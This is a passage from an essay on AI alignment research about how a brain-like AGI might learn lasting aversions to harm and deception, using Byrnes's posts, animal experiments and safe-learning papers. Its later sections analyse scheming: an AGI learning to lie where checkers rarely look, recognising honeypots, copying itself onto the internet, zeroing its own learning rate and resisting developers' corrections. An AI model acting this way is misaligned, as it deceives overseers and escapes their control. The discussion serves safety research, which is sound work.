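The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that none of this special machinery is necessary, because empathy follows naturally once a system has learned to value its own states. Someone else's pain resembles one's own, so the learned dislike carries over. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. The finding that rats needed to have felt the shock themselves fits both accounts, since in both a learner's response to another's pain builds on its experience of its own. The disagreement matters because, if Millidge were right, an AGI that disliked damage to itself might come to dislike damage to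 others without further design.

Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, but calls the circuit for compassion and spite new and speculative. He lists several ways it can miss someone's suffering even if it works as he describes, each corresponding to a number in the product. People may not be thinking of the victim, or may see him as less than a person (*G* = 0). They may regard him as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe that he is doing fine. Because the victim's pain is unpleasant to think about, the circuit also rewards people for finding ways to miss it. Looking away ends the unpleasant thought just as helping would, usually with less effort. Byrnes is more puzzled that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. He suggests that they enjoy the idea of being seen as compassionate, and that anxiety sometimes forces their attention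 back.

### Why deception has no outward sign

Deceiving someone here means trying to make them believe something one thinks is false. Suppose Ann tells Bill that the bridge is open. If she believes it, she is honest, even if she is mistaken. If she thinks the bridge is closed and wants him to waste an hour, she is trying to deceive him, even if workers reopened it that morning and her statement is true. Ann's words and Bill's reaction could be identical in all these cases. Whether she is trying to deceive him depends on what she believes and why she spoke.

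Liars do not reliably give themselves away, either. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments and found that people distinguished lies from truths correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A brain-like AGI might not even have a face or voice that could reveal it was lying.

Sympathy doesn't help much here, because someone who has believed a lie usually feels fine until he finds out. Byrnes's theory even implies that no innate social reaction could respond directly to a false belief. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* argues that such reactions can respond only to what other people seem to feel. If Byrnes imagines that someone is looking at a saxophone, his brainstem can't use that information, because it has circuits for arousal, goosebumps and pain but none for saxophones. It has no circuits for what another person believes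 about a bridge either.

Yet people do avoid lying. In a common experiment, participants roll a die in private and are paid more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but the experimenters know what the average should be. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, combined 90 similar studies and found that participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If each report paid its number in dollars, honest people would earn $3.50 on average and people who always reported six would earn $6. Participants who gave up three-quarters of the difference would average about $4.10. From further experiments of their own, Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

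These results make it plausible that a creature with human drives and a human upbringing can come to dislike lying for its own sake, at least when the gain is a few dollars. They do not show that the aversion is innate, since every participant had grown up being told not to lie. They also cover only false reports, and there are other ways to deceive.

### Honesty from a dislike of confusion

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suggests where such a dislike might come from. His explanation relies on Approval Reward, a second product of the same circuit. This is the pleasure you feel when someone important seems to feel good while thinking about you. In time, you feel it when just imagining how others would see you, and so you come to take pride in certain traits.

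Byrnes uses a wine connoisseur called Bob to describe two ways a trait can become a source of pride. In the "person-first" way, people Bob admires think highly of wine connoisseurs, so he becomes one. In the "desire-first" way, Bob loves wine, so he comes to like people who know about it, and then takes pride in being such a person himself.

Honesty could grow in the desire-first way from an innate dislike of being confused and a matching delight in understanding things. Someone with these feelings admires people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and comes to take pride in doing the same. Byrnes explains his own scrupulousness about honesty this way. He thinks the dislike of confusion would make an AGI safer only through its link to how the AGI treats others, because any agent that pursues goals will want to understand its surroundings.

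The weak point is the link between disliking one's own confusion and not wanting to confuse others. A liar can deceive someone without becoming confused himself, so disliking his own confusion gives him no reason to be honest with others. Byrnes used to explain the link by people's tendency to assume that others share their tastes, but a clever AGI would soon correct a false assumption. He now leans towards a kind of cross-talk between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others, which would not depend on any mistake. He is unsure how it works and thinks the question is worth settling. He also concedes that nobody who knew about algorithms but not about people would propose such a roundabout route to honesty. Apart from the neuroscience, his evidence is introspection and the impression that many people who do good work on AI safety share this temperament.

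Byrnes prefers this route because he expects the person-first one to produce an agent that only seems honest. Suppose a human judge, whom Byrnes calls Hugh, approves or disapproves of what the agent tells him. In an invented set of 100 answers, 85 are honest and sound honest, 10 are dishonest but sound honest, and 5 are honest but sound evasive. Hugh approves of the 95 that sound honest, so sounding honest predicts his approval perfectly. Being honest predicts it less well, because he approves of 85 of the 90 honest answers (94%) and all 10 dishonest ones. A learner that shares its prediction errors among all the features present, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, will end up crediting how honest the answer sounds. It then predicts approval correctly, so no error remains from which it could learn the value of honesty.

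Byrnes adds that a listener's immediate reaction depends on how the agent comes across, so an agent that learns by prediction will learn this early. He therefore doubts that a designer could let the agent learn honesty from approval and then stop the learning before the agent discovers flattery.

### Three designs and five cases

The first design penalizes outward signs of harm or deception, such as injuries, cries, complaints and statements that a fact-checker finds false. Byrnes calls this kind of reward behaviorist and objects that it teaches an agent to avoid getting caught.

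The second design penalizes the agent's internal states. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes considers three ways to give a reward function access to learned concepts of emotion. Programmers could copy the brain's method and let the agent learn from its own emotions. They could build the concepts by hand, which he thinks would fail because most of the work lies in connecting a concept to everything else in the world. Or they could let the agent watch a lot of video, then search its network for the concepts it has formed and label them. He tentatively leans towards the third option.

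A label on the concept of deception would not be enough, because novelists and fraud investigators think about deception all day. On the definition above, the penalty should apply when three things are true of the agent:

1. It thinks that some claim is probably false.
2. It expects its words or actions to make someone more confident of the claim.
3. It chose them because of that expectation.

A house seller meets all three conditions if she thinks there is only a 5% chance that the roof is sound and picks a phrase that she expects to raise the buyer's estimate from 50% to 80%. A novelist doesn't meet the second condition, because readers don't come to believe the plot. The programmers would have to find and label the agent's own beliefs, its beliefs about what other people believe, and its reasons for acting, which is much harder than finding one concept.

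The third design gives the agent a drive, such as Sympathy Reward or a dislike of confusion, and relies on upbringing to turn it into an aversion to harm or deception. Byrnes would have the agent watch people on video to develop sympathy, and talk with real people to develop a wish for approval. Ordinary machine learning can already detect faces and speech, and programmers could tune the detectors to people and choose whose approval counts.

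The table shows how the designs would probably treat five cases.

| Case | Verdict most people would want | Penalty on outward signs | Penalty on internal states | Drive that grows into an aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon cuts a patient | Allow | Penalizes the wound | Depends on the label for harm | Allows it if relief outweighs pain |
| Poker player bluffs | Allow | Allows | Penalizes, unless the label exempts games | Unclear |
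| White lie about a gift | Disputed | Allows | Penalizes | Sympathy for it, pride in honesty against |
| True statement meant to mislead | Penalize | Allows | Penalizes | Pride in clarity may oppose it |
| Harm to someone never seen | Penalize | Allows | Penalizes if the agent foresees it | Penalizes weakly |

A surgeon wounds a patient and causes some pain to prevent something worse. A wound detector can't take the prevented illness into account, and a detector for cries would teach the agent to sedate people. A label on the agent's concept of injury would also ignore the prevented illness. It would have to label the concept of making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, which requires the agent to compare two futures. Sympathy can weigh later relief against present pain, but it can also lead the agent to operate on a patient who has refused. Byrnes warns that sympathy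 by itself favours making people feel good whether they agree or not, and that a powerful agent with no other motive might put everyone on a heroin drip. He thinks Approval Reward restrains this in people by making them respect other people's wishes and social norms.

A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand wants her opponent to think it is strong, so she meets all three conditions for deception. People don't object, because the players have all agreed to it. A designer could exempt games, but would then need a label for consent, and would also have to prevent the agent from treating a business negotiation as a game. The first design correctly allows the bluff, but only because a bet isn't a statement that a fact-checker could call false, not because the players consented. Many scrupulously honest people play poker, so people can evidently take pride in honesty and still make this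 exception. They presumably learned it from other players, and an AGI with human-like social drives might do the same, but nobody can say in advance what it would exempt.

Designers first have to decide whether they want an agent to tell white lies. Some people think it kind to praise an ugly jumper, while others would not want a machine that millions consult to tell them what they like to hear. An agent trained on outward signs has a strong incentive to lie, because the lie makes the recipient smile. Sympathy and the wish for approval also favour the lie. Byrnes wants pride in truth-telling to outweigh them, and describes his goal as a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". He acknowledges that people don't generally regard such behaviour as kind, so an agent that learned helpfulness from what most people call helpful would probably become a flatterer.

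The seller with the leaking roof might say that nobody has ever complained about it, which is true because the house has stood empty. A fact-checker would pass the statement, but it counts as deception under the three conditions because they concern what the seller is trying to make the buyer believe. This is the strongest argument for the second design. An aversion that grew from a dislike of confusion is less dependable here, because the misled buyer doesn't feel confused and may leave with a clearer but wrong picture of the house. The agent would have to care whether the listener's picture is accurate, and accuracy is harder to detect and produce than a feeling of clarity.

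Harm to someone the agent never meets, such as a family who drink from a river years after a factory polluted it, gives the agent's sensors nothing to detect at the time. The second and third designs can respond to this harm only if the agent thinks of the family. In principle the thought is enough, because Byrnes's predictors respond to thoughts, but unknown people downstream are unlikely to engage the circuit as strongly as someone the agent can see.

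Both designs also make it unpleasant for the agent to learn that it is harming someone. An agent that investigates where the waste goes discovers a victim and is penalized if it carries on, while one that never asks can continue without a penalty. The second agent would be avoiding a thought, as people do when they look away from a suffering friend, and nothing would correct the avoidance. A penalty on outward signs doesn't reward ignorance like this, as long as somebody eventually measures the river and tells the agent the result. An innate dislike of confusion might help more here than it does with lying, because it would give the agent a reason to ask where the waste goes.

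## Whether an aversion should go on learning

A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its developers had finished training it, and its aversions could change as it learned. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) argues that letting them change and preventing them from changing are both dangerous, and he offers no solution.

Byrnes divides what a brain-like AGI would learn into knowledge and desires. If someone tells him that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, he knows something new but wants the same things as before. If he tries a new activity and enjoys it, he has a new desire. In the actor-critic model, learning a desire means that the critic revises *V*. Developers could not stop the AGI from acquiring knowledge, because an AGI that stopped finding out how the world works couldn't do anything important, but they could stop or limit its learning of desires.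 That might make the AGI less capable, since habits depend on this kind of learning, but Byrnes expects that planning could make up for much of the loss.

### Too much learning and too little

Byrnes calls the learning of desires "sculpting", because it gradually shapes them to match the reward function. With too much sculpting, the agent's desires match the reward function's mistakes too. Suppose an AGI gets a penalty whenever it visibly upsets someone. At first it may also dislike upsetting people who hide their feelings. This broader dislike is closer to what the designer wants than the reward function is, but it fades a little each time the AGI upsets such a person and gets no penalty.

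In specification gaming, an agent scores well on its objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Byrnes gives the extreme example of an AGI that is rewarded for positive feedback and gets that feedback by kidnapping people's families. He thinks the learning algorithm steadily pushes the agent toward specification gaming, so any plan to prevent it has to work against the algorithm.

The simplest plan is to stop the agent from learning desires after a set time, as engineers stop training an ordinary network before it begins to fit the noise in its data. This helps only if the agent learns the intended desire first. Byrnes sees no reason to expect that order, and in his example an agent learns to sound honest before it learns to be honest.

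Too little sculpting has its own dangers. A lesser one is that the agent keeps whatever desires it had when sculpting stopped, which may depend on chance or the order of its experiences. Its behaviour is then harder to predict than that of an agent that maximizes a reward function its designers can read. The greater danger is that desires refer to concepts, which change as the agent learns more about the world. Suppose an AGI with a fixed liking for helpfulness considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. This fits some of what people mean by helpfulness and conflicts with the rest. A person would think it over and consult her feelings until she reached a view. An AGI without human-like social drives would have no such feelings. Byrnes suggests that it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old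 concepts with new ones that have no feelings attached, and become indifferent.

He thinks people underestimate this danger because a phrase like "human flourishing" seems easy to apply to new cases. When people ask whether a strange future counts as flourishing, they are largely asking whether it seems good to them, so their answer always fits their values. An AGI that had only learned how people use the phrase would not be asking the same question.

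A commenter on the essay doubted that an AGI would be so helpless, because language models already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they learned from human text and later training. Byrnes replied that this is why today's models are basically fine, but he expects future AGI to learn without imitating people. The models are therefore evidence that a machine can acquire useful moral intuitions, but a brain-like AGI would have to get them some other way.

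### The updating dilemma

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes restates the problem as the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Some system labels events as good or bad, or honest or dishonest, and these labels train the AGI's gut reactions, which influence what it wants.

If the AGI keeps updating from new labels, Goodhart's law applies, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once someone works to score well on it. Eventually something new, such as an invention, produces cases in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If the AGI updates for a while and then stops, the labels it learned from lose their meaning, because the world and the AGI's understanding of it both change, leaving its old reactions attached to concepts that no longer refer to the same things.

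Byrnes pairs this with a "value drift dilemma". Developers who don't lock in a value such as the wrongness of torture can't predict what the AGI will want after technology has changed greatly, but locking it in rules out moral growth and makes the AGI brittle. He admits that he has repeatedly rejected an approach because of one side of a dilemma, switched to a second approach, and rejected that because of the other side. He now regards both dilemmas as unavoidable, and as ones people would face even if nobody could build AGI.

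If he had to choose, he would mostly keep the learning on, because people already live that way and he thinks an AGI could use foresight to protect the values that matter to it. He would also have the first such AGI advise people about AI risk instead of deploying new technology. He thinks philosophical reflection alone can overturn an agent's concepts, so the advisory role would postpone only some of the changes that cause trouble.

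### Fears that evidence does not reach

In the 2025 essay, Byrnes connects too little updating with an idea from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In *Trapped priors as a basic problem of rationality*, Alexander (2021) notes that perception combines raw sensation with what a person already expects, so a strong enough expectation distorts the experience that should correct it. For example, a man with a phobia of dogs who meets a calm dog finds the meeting terrifying, and so learns little from the dog's good behaviour.

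A small change to the learning rule shows the effect. Suppose the man expects −1 and nothing happens, which counts as 0. If his experience is 90% expectation and 10% reality, it comes to −0.9. The error is then only 0.1, and with a learning rate of 0.2 his expectation moves to −0.98. After ten encounters with calm dogs it is about −0.82, compared with −0.11 for an unbiased learner. His fear still fades, but very slowly. It would stay fixed only if his experience were 100% expectation. Alexander also describes political and religious convictions that contrary information strengthens. Those need some further mechanism, because in this model a harmless encounter never feels worse than the man expected.

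Byrnes describes a more complete trap. In his spider example, the learned predictor can make a person jittery without the innate detector. When the brainstem relies on the predictor ("defer-to-predictor mode"), the prediction causes the reaction it predicts. If the mere thought of a spider makes someone jittery, nothing in her brain registers that garden spiders don't warrant it. Byrnes thinks such a reaction may survive thousands of encounters and that changing it may take carefully designed exposure therapy.

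A phobia sustained by avoidance looks the same from outside as the one in Alexander's example. A woman who crosses the street whenever she sees a dog never gets evidence that dogs can be safe, and she might learn at the normal rate if someone kept her near a calm one. The man in Alexander's example already has that evidence, but the encounter has to feel different for him to learn from it. This is a reason to start with a small dog at a distance, when his fear is weak enough for him to notice the calm. Many real phobias probably involve both problems. If an AGI kept an unreasonable aversion, its developer would likewise need to find out which problem it had. More experience would help if the AGI had been avoiding the thing, but if its own predictor was supplying the penalty, the correction would have to come from a signal outside the predictor.

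Byrnes regards reactions that get stuck in this way as exceptions, since most of what animals learn keeps adjusting to the regularities around them. But in 2025 he thought a similar pause in learning helped to explain human kindness. He imagined an all-powerful being offering him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he pressed a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens he would never meet. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know. He argued that people learn compassion when others are physically present and do not unlearn it when others are absent, because the relevant learning is then switched off.

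He has since partly withdrawn this argument. In *Notes on technical alignment*, he attributes his refusal mainly to a reward function that responds to the right thing, his belief about whether the aliens are happy. He now says that too little updating by itself produces phobias and risk aversion, and he does not expect it to produce kindness. This seems right, because switching off learning preserves whatever the agent happens to have learned. An AGI whose fear of harming people stopped updating too soon might refuse to perform surgery while feeling nothing for the patient.

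### Staying away from what would change you

An agent can also choose to protect its desires. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", in which an agent avoids a situation because it expects the experience to change what it wants. The dog that jumps the barrier also never finds out what would happen if it stayed, but it jumps because of the tone. Deliberate incomplete exploration requires an agent that understands how it learns and can foresee the result.

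One AGI dislikes deceiving people and suspects that if it ever closed a deal with a lie, it would enjoy the gain and start to like lying, so it never tries. Another was penalized early in training for giving users bad news and now dislikes doing so. It suspects that it would stop minding with practice, but it avoids the practice because it disapproves of upsetting people. Neither AGI tries the behavior it dislikes, so no prediction error occurs and the aversion doesn't change. This preserves honesty in the first AGI and evasiveness in the second. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls something similar "exploration hacking", but Byrnes finds the term's negative tone misleading because the mechanism can preserve an aversion whether or not the designer wanted it.

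An AGI might also have more direct ways to keep its desires from changing, such as hacking into its own code and setting its learning rate to zero. Byrnes expects most AGIs to want to protect their desires in some way, because an agent usually achieves its long-term plans only if it continues to want them. A campaigner halfway through a nuclear disarmament project would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. Byrnes calls this self-protection a very strong default but not a certainty, since an agent can have other desires that make it accept change. People, for example, often welcome changes in their desires as they get older. Another commenter answered that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, and that a far more capable AGI would.

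If the default holds, developers would have the most power over an AGI's aversions early in training, before it understood how training changed it. Later, the AGI might help them preserve a good aversion, but it might also obstruct their efforts to correct a bad one.

### Networks that forget what they avoid

All of this assumes that an aversion lasts unless some experience changes it, which may not be true in artificial neural networks. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that game-playing networks forget dangers because they have become good at avoiding them.

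They used the deep Q-network, a standard game-playing algorithm at the time, which estimates how much reward will follow each possible move. In one deliberately simple game, a player stands on a hill that rises to the right and can step left or right on each turn. She earns more the higher she stands, but the game ends if she goes over the edge at the top. The best policy is to climb close to the edge and step back whenever necessary. The network learned this quickly, but with continued training it began to move right wherever it was, and fell off again.

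The network learned from a store of recent moves. Once it avoided the edge, newer moves gradually replaced its falls in the store, leaving only moves in which higher was better. A bigger store would only postpone the problem. If 20 falls occur in the first 10,000 moves, they make up 0.2% of all experience then but 0.0002% after ten million moves. Losing the falls matters because a network uses the same connections for every position, so what it learns about the slope changes its estimate for the edge. If the agent instead kept a separate entry for each position, as the small models in earlier sections do for each situation, the entry for the edge would stay the same while the agent avoided it.

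The dogs that always jumped kept their old belief about the shock because nothing contradicted it, whereas the network forgot what it had learned about the fall once falls stopped appearing in its training data. As Lipton and colleagues point out, a large penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty disappears from the stored experiences along with the fall.

Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, with its own memory. Whenever a catastrophe happened, the moves just before it went into a permanent store of dangerous situations. Moves from safer stretches of play went into another store, and the fear model trained on equal numbers from each. It learned to estimate the probability that a catastrophe was only a few moves away, and this estimate reduced the value that the game-playing network learned to aim for:

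Target = *r* + (best value available in the next situation) − *λ* × *F*(next situation)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *F* is the estimated probability of catastrophe, and *λ* sets how much fear counts. On the hill, a move earned at most 1 and *λ* was 40, so a 10% chance of falling carried a penalty four times the largest reward for a single move. All the networks with a fear model stopped falling within 14 games. Training more often on remembered catastrophes, without a fear model, did not help.

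The fear model had to warn early enough for the agent to avoid a catastrophe. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, it at first learned to warn only five moves ahead, too late to save the pole, and some runs had many catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues then had it warn 20 moves ahead. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the fear model increased the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same, while in *Asteroids* it improved both.

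Lipton and colleagues also proved that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an accurate fear model reduces the average reward per move by at most *λ* multiplied by the share of time that the best policy spends near danger. With *λ* at 40, this limit is 0.04 if the share is one move in a thousand. If the share is one in forty, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because the loss could never be larger than that. The limit is therefore least useful where the best result lies right beside the catastrophe, as in their example of a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave. The method also needs someone to recognize a catastrophe after it has happened, and a successful lie is much harder to recognize than a lost life.

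Newer methods still forget. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated robot arm on a series of tasks, with a penalty for tipping over a coffee mug. One algorithm learned to protect the mug while turning a tap, but began tipping it when the task changed to pressing a button. It tipped the mug again when the button task was repeated later, although the rule about the mug had never changed. A second algorithm, which limited changes to the connections important for earlier tasks and subtracted the penalty from its reward, avoided these relapses but completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for the first.

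We don't know whether a brain-like AGI would forget like this. Animals seem less prone to it, since Gantt's dogs still reacted to a signal for shock years after the last shock. A designer who copied the brain's learning algorithm might get the same durability, but one who used ordinary networks for part of the system should expect successful avoidance to make some aversions disappear.

### Learning only when a trusted sensor sees the event

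A designer could let an aversion learn only in certain situations, rather than constantly or not at all. Byrnes thinks human compassion already works this way, with the innate detectors for other people as the trusted sensor for those situations.

Suppose an AGI's developers check one conversation in a thousand thoroughly enough to find any lie, and give each lie they find a reward of −1. If the AGI learned from every conversation, lying would bring an average reward of −0.001, and its dislike of lying would shrink to almost nothing. If it learned about lying only from the checked conversations, the dislike would settle at −1, because the unchecked conversations would no longer count as evidence that lying is harmless.

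A learned dislike of lying can keep an AGI honest when developers rarely check its conversations, but only if the dislike guides its choices directly. The AGI would keep learning about the world and find out how rare the checks were, so if it planned only by forecasting its future reward, it would lie. It also has to be unable to tell which conversations the developers will check.

The drawback is that the sensor determines what the aversion is about, so the sensor's mistakes carry over to the aversion. In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes worries that an AGI with human-like detectors might fail to recognize some people as people, or might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The aversion never learns in situations where the sensor detects nothing, so a mistake there is as permanent as a phobia. When the sensor does detect something, learning continues and Goodhart's law applies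 again. The AGI may also influence how often the sensor gets a clear view. In an imaginary debate by Byrnes, one side argues that people need occasional real contact with others to stay decent. If the same is true of an AGI, checks that were too rare would let its aversion drift away from what people mean by honesty, even if the aversion stayed just as strong.

### Supervised exposure

If an aversion has spread too far, developers could use a form of response prevention. They would put the AGI in a harmless situation that it normally avoids, block the avoidance and let it learn that no penalty follows. For example, an AGI that had come to dislike all untrue statements would have to write a novel. Unlike letting the aversion resume learning in general, this corrects only the cases the developers choose.

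The developers would have to know which cases are harmless, though, and could present only those they had thought of. In Solomon's experiments, the dogs stopped jumping while the glass barrier was in place and later started again. An AGI might likewise learn that novels are acceptable when a trainer insists, and refuse the next user who asks for one. Varying the trainers and settings would probably help. If the AGI's own predictor supplied the penalty, writing the novel would feel as bad as the AGI expected every time, so the developers would first have to make the predictor learn from their signal.

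Exposure also removes good aversions. Anyone who could block an AGI's refusals and suppress its penalties could train it out of honesty by the same method, so developers would have to restrict access to it. In the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a reader suggested that an AGI might use something like exposure therapy to weaken its own short-term aversions when they got in the way of its long-term goals. He compared this with a commuter whose quickest route runs through a foul-smelling passage. She dislikes walking through the smell, but that gives her no reason to avoid wearing a mask. Similarly, an AGI that merely finds lying unpleasant has no objection to a plan that would make lying pleasant. It would resist such a plan only if it also cared about remaining honest, and in that case it might resist its developers' corrections too.

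### Prohibitions that never change

For a few acts, a designer might want an aversion that nothing can alter. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) comes close to this by letting a network keep learning without unlearning its avoidance of a list of forbidden moves. The method starts with a network that already behaves safely and calculates a range within which each connection can change without making any forbidden move the network's first choice. As the network trains on a new task, the algorithm moves any connection that leaves its range back to the limit.

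They tested the method on small grid worlds. In one, an agent learns to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and then learns a second lake with the holes in different places. After ordinary retraining, the agent stayed out of the holes on the original lake in 10% of attempts and never reached the goal. With the method that protects important connections, which Coursey and colleagues also used, it stayed out of the holes in 60% of attempts and reached the goal in 30%. With SafeAdapt, it never fell in and reached the goal in 90%. All three agents learned the second lake perfectly. On larger lakes, the SafeAdapt agent did slightly worse than the others on the new task but never fell into a hole on the old one.

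The guarantee covers only moves that the designer can list in advance, in a world with a limited number of situations, and only for an agent that always takes its first choice. A designer could perhaps list acts that a program can recognize, such as an AGI changing its own learning rate, but no one could list every lie. Like any fixed aversion, the rule also would not stop an AGI that invented a new way to reach the same result as a forbidden move.

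An alternative is to leave the network unconstrained and add a filter that blocks forbidden moves. Anisimov and colleagues object that a filter may hide the network's loss of safe behavior, leaving safety entirely dependent on the filter. Their own method avoids this problem, but the permitted ranges may contain no setting that performs well on the new task. In that case, the developers have to give up either the task or the safety guarantee.

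## Aversions to being caught rather than to the act

Developers who check a small share of an AGI's conversations for lies can keep it honest in all of them only if it can't tell which ones they check. If it can tell, it may learn to lie in the others. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that penalties for lying will normally have this result, and that almost every reward function in the research literature has the same flaw. "RL" means reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties.

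### Why the aversion would shift

A behaviorist reward depends only on an agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Both common ways of writing a reward function produce such rewards. Designers of game-playing agents usually reward an outcome, such as a high score. Developers of chatbots often train a second model on examples of good and bad answers, then use it to score each new answer.

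Applied to lying, Byrnes's argument has five steps:

1. An agent can learn a rule against lying only by sometimes lying and getting a penalty.
2. No checker notices every lie, least of all the borderline ones. An unnoticed lie earns at least as much as an honest answer, and often more.
3. A capable agent can learn which lies people tend to notice.
4. Learning attaches dislike to whatever best predicts the penalty, and getting noticed predicts it better than lying does.
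5. The agent therefore comes to dislike getting noticed, and to like lies that it can get away with.

Byrnes also predicts that such an agent would scheme, pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control or seize power. For example, an AGI that wanted to write an excellent scientific paper could secretly copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could run experiments and hire ghostwriters. He admits that the argument for this prediction isn't conclusive, because learning algorithms often miss the strategy that would get the most reward. The claim about what the agent comes to dislike doesn't depend on this prediction.

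### Two kinds of lie

Suppose a lie gains the AGI 1, getting caught costs it 10, and people catch 20% of its lies. On average, a lie is worth:

1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1

An AGI that puts all lies in one category will avoid them. But suppose half of its opportunities to lie concern facts that users can look up, and the other half concern its own reasoning, which they can't see. People catch 38% of the first kind of lie and 2% of the second, so the overall rate is still 20%. The values are:

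Lies about facts: 1 − 0.38 × 10 = −2.8

Lies about its reasoning: 1 − 0.02 × 10 = +0.8

Once the AGI distinguishes the two kinds of lie, it remains averse only to lies about facts. The penalty and the overall detection rate are unchanged.

The aversion can disappear quickly. If the AGI starts by valuing lies about its reasoning at −1 and has a learning rate of 0.2, four unpunished lies raise the value to −0.6, −0.28, −0.02 and then +0.18. The AGI has about a 92% chance of telling four such lies without getting caught.

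A harsher penalty helps up to a point. Lying is the better choice whenever the chance of detection is below the gain divided by the penalty, which is 10% in this example. With a penalty of 100, the threshold falls to 1%, and lies about the AGI's reasoning, which are caught 2% of the time, are worth −1. But checkers will also make mistakes. If they penalize 2% of honest answers too, an honest answer is worth −2, so the lie is still better by 1. With a penalty of 1,000, the lie is worth −19 and the honest answer −20. No penalty can make honesty the better choice unless checkers penalize lies more often than honest answers. An AGI that could decline to answer would do that instead, and developers already have to guard against such excessive caution.

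The calculation also depends on the lie bringing some gain. Without any gain, the two kinds of lie would be worth −3.8 and −0.2, and the AGI would avoid both. Developers could therefore help by reducing the gain from lying, for instance by not rewarding answers for sounding confident. They could hardly remove every gain, because an agent with any goals will sometimes benefit from someone else's false belief.

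### The prisoner and the scone

Developers might try to fill the gap with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave that look real to the AGI. If the AGI were penalized every time it misbehaved in one, it might stop wanting to misbehave.

Byrnes answers with the example of a prisoner who tries to escape several times and is caught and harshly punished each time. One day a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting to take the other prisoners to a country that won't send them back. Nobody expects the man to stay in the empty prison and wait for the police, as he would if punishment had removed his wish to escape. He has learned only that attempts like his earlier ones fail.

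Byrnes compares this with buying a bad scone, after which he still believes there are good ones but looks more carefully at the next. In the same way, an AGI that fell for a honeypot would still like rule-breaking that succeeds and would get better at recognizing traps.

The prisoner example makes it plausible that punishment leaves a desire intact when the desire has a source of its own. The prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, for reasons the punishment did not affect. Someone who had tried a door out of idle curiosity might well lose interest after one beating. The example is therefore weaker evidence for the general claim, and in particular for its application to an AGI that has so far gained little from lying.

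Honeypots can still deter. Suppose one in ten of the AGI's opportunities to lie about its reasoning is staged, and it always gets caught in those. The chance of detection rises from 2% to:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118

The lie is then worth 1 − 1.18 = −0.18, so the AGI refrains as long as it can't tell staged opportunities from real ones. Byrnes expects very powerful AIs to be able to tell them apart. He recommends honeypots for checking an AGI's motivations, but not as the main way to change them.

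### Punishment and its signals

Animals, too, learn when a punishment applies. Solomon gives housebreaking as an example of very effective punishment. The owner punishes a dog for urinating indoors but not outdoors, so the dog learns to wait until it is outside. The indoor surroundings signal punishment, and the dog has no general aversion to urinating.

In 1966 the behaviourists Nathan Azrin and William Holz described the same pattern in laboratory animals. An animal that always gets food for a response, but also gets shocks for it while a particular signal is on, responds less during that signal. Responding recovers during another signal that means no shocks will come. The food corresponds to the gain from lying, and the second signal to a low chance of detection.

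Psychologists have debated how much punishment weakens a response. In 1944 William Estes shocked rats for pressing a lever that no longer produced food. They stopped pressing sooner than they would have without shocks, but pressing increased again when the shocks ended. This encouraged the view, popularised by B. F. Skinner, that punishment suppresses behaviour only temporarily. Azrin and Holz proposed instead that the shock had come to signal that there would be no food, so its removal gave the rats some reason to try again. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) found some support for this idea in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, but they attributed most of the changes in responding to the unpleasantness of the shock, which reduced responding only while the shocks continued.

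The same shock can have opposite effects depending on what it predicts. Solomon describes cats that were shocked while eating and became so afraid of the food that some starved themselves. Cats that had learned that a shock signalled available food began eating within five seconds. So if an AGI got mild penalties mostly when it was close to a large gain, it might come to treat them as signs that it was on the right track.

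Solomon also discusses experiments by Neal Miller and his collaborators. Rats that had learned to run down an alley for food stopped after getting shocked there, but ran again when moved to a similar alley. Miller concluded that the tendency to avoid weakens faster than the tendency to approach as the surroundings change. If that held for an AGI, its liking for the gains from lying would carry over to new situations better than its fear of the penalty.

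Solomon thought that these experiments favoured approach because the rats had practised running to the food many times but had never been trained to run away from it. He suggested shocking them near the food until they had gone all the way back to the start, and guessed that approach and avoidance would then generalize about equally. He reasoned that if a punished animal has also learned something definite to do instead, it must lose two habits before it returns to the old behaviour. He had not yet tested this, but it suggests that developers should train an AGI in what to say instead when a lie would be useful, as well as penalizing lies.

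### Dogs alone with forbidden food

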